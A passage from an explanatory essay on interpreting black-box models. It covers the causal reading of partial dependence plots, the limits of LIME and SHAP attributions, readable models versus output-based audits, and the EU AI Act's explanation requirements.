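Under certain conditions, a partial dependence plot describes more than the model. It also shows what would happen to real outcomes if someone changed the thing that an input measures. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula for the plot matches one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects:

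E[Y | do(X = v)] = average over C of E[Y | X = v, C].

The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to v for everyone. On the right, C stands for the other variables, with their usual distribution in the population. If C contains all the model's other features and the model predicts the expected outcome accurately, the right side is the partial dependence plot. Pearl's formula holds if C meets two conditions, known as the back-door criterion:

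- X does not affect any of the variables in C.
- C blocks every back-door path between X and the outcome. Such a path usually runs through a common cause of the two, which would create a correlation even if X had no effect.

The lender's models differ on the second condition. Seasonal work affects both the type of income and the risk of default, and the pooled model leaves it out. The pooled curve, which rises from 10% to 26.5%, therefore mixes the effect of income type with the difference in risk between seasonal and other workers. The group-aware model includes seasonal work. If nothing else affects both income and default, the rise in its curve from 10% to 29% is the average effect of making everyone's income irregular.

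Zhao and Hastie apply this reasoning to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't affect any of the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features account for all common causes. Under these assumptions, plots from three kinds of model suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie say the drop might instead come from a common cause missing from the data. Their assumptions are a matter of judgement because, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains, observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion.

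The same housing data show what happens when X affects the other features. In the raw data, houses far from the city's employment centres cost more, but in the ICE curves, moving a house closer raises its predicted price, mainly at very short distances. Both results can be right, because areas near the centres may have more crime, which lowers prices, while buyers comparing otherwise similar areas pay more for a shorter commute. The curves hold crime constant, so they leave out any effect of distance that works through crime. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show this kind of direct effect and proposes a separate plot for the total effect.

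Even a correct causal reading can be dangerous to act on. In the pneumonia records, asthma may really have lowered the risk of death, but only because patients with asthma received intensive care. A hospital relying on the model might withhold that care. Zhao and Hastie recommend using the plots as a source of causal hypotheses and testing these with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

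### Whether the model has a person's reasons

Attributions often look like reasons, but they don't include the conditions under which a reason stops applying. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues that Haufe and colleagues quote, LIME lists a patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the prediction. A doctor might give the same list, but would also know that the headache would no longer suggest flu if the patient had just hit their head.

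To test whether a model accounts for a reason to make an exception, an auditor can build pairs of cases that differ only in whether that reason applies, such as two patients with headaches, one of whom has a head injury. This works only if the model has an input that records the injury. A loan officer who treats irregular income as a warning sign might make an exception after learning that the applicant is a seasonal worker, but the pooled model can't.

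A model that passes many such tests gives the answers a careful person would give to those cases, but it may reach them differently, for example by using a correlated feature that the tests didn't vary. To establish that it follows the same steps as a person, researchers would have to examine its internal calculations. LIME, KernelSHAP and partial dependence plots don't do this, because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. The difference between giving the same answers and following the same steps is easy to miss, especially since explanations can make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

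### Simple models, output tests and the law

One response to these problems is to replace black boxes with models that people can read directly. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to after-the-fact explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). The group-aware model supports her view. People can see from its four numbers that income makes no difference for seasonal workers, which the SHAP value of +7.6 points obscures. The results of Günther and colleagues also support her view, since SHAP is most informative about shallow trees, which people can often read without SHAP.

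Haufe and colleagues reply that readable models can be just as easy to misinterpret. The blood-pressure score is a very simple model, but its negative weight for age could still lead readers to conclude that age is protective. The pooled lending model is just as easy to read, yet its error is still invisible. Haufe and colleagues also reject the idea that developers face a simple choice between accuracy and interpretability, because nobody can interpret even a linear model properly without knowing how its features are related.

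Many audits don't require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. To measure how often the lender refuses reliable borrowers in each group, an auditor needs only its decisions and the repayment records. A single query shows whether a different entry for income would have changed one applicant's result. Both questions are about inputs and outputs, so these tests work equally well for a neural network and a table of four numbers. They provide weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, since the auditor can test only a small share of the possible inputs. A readable model has an advantage there because its formula also covers untested cases.

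The law increasingly requires explanations without settling what kind is sufficient. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of a legal right to an explanation, and note that its interpretation is still disputed. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which Haufe and colleagues quote, would have required developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them could interpret the output and use it appropriately. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single predictions could meet the Act's requirements without extra guarantees about the model. Existing standards offer little help in choosing a method. Haufe and colleagues reviewed several, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and a preliminary German standard, and found them too abstract to specify how developers should use explanations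 in a particular application.

Popoola and Sheppard warn that whoever controls a model can make its SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. A regulator that accepts attributions or plots as evidence should therefore be able to query the model itself and compare its predictions with recorded outcomes in each group.
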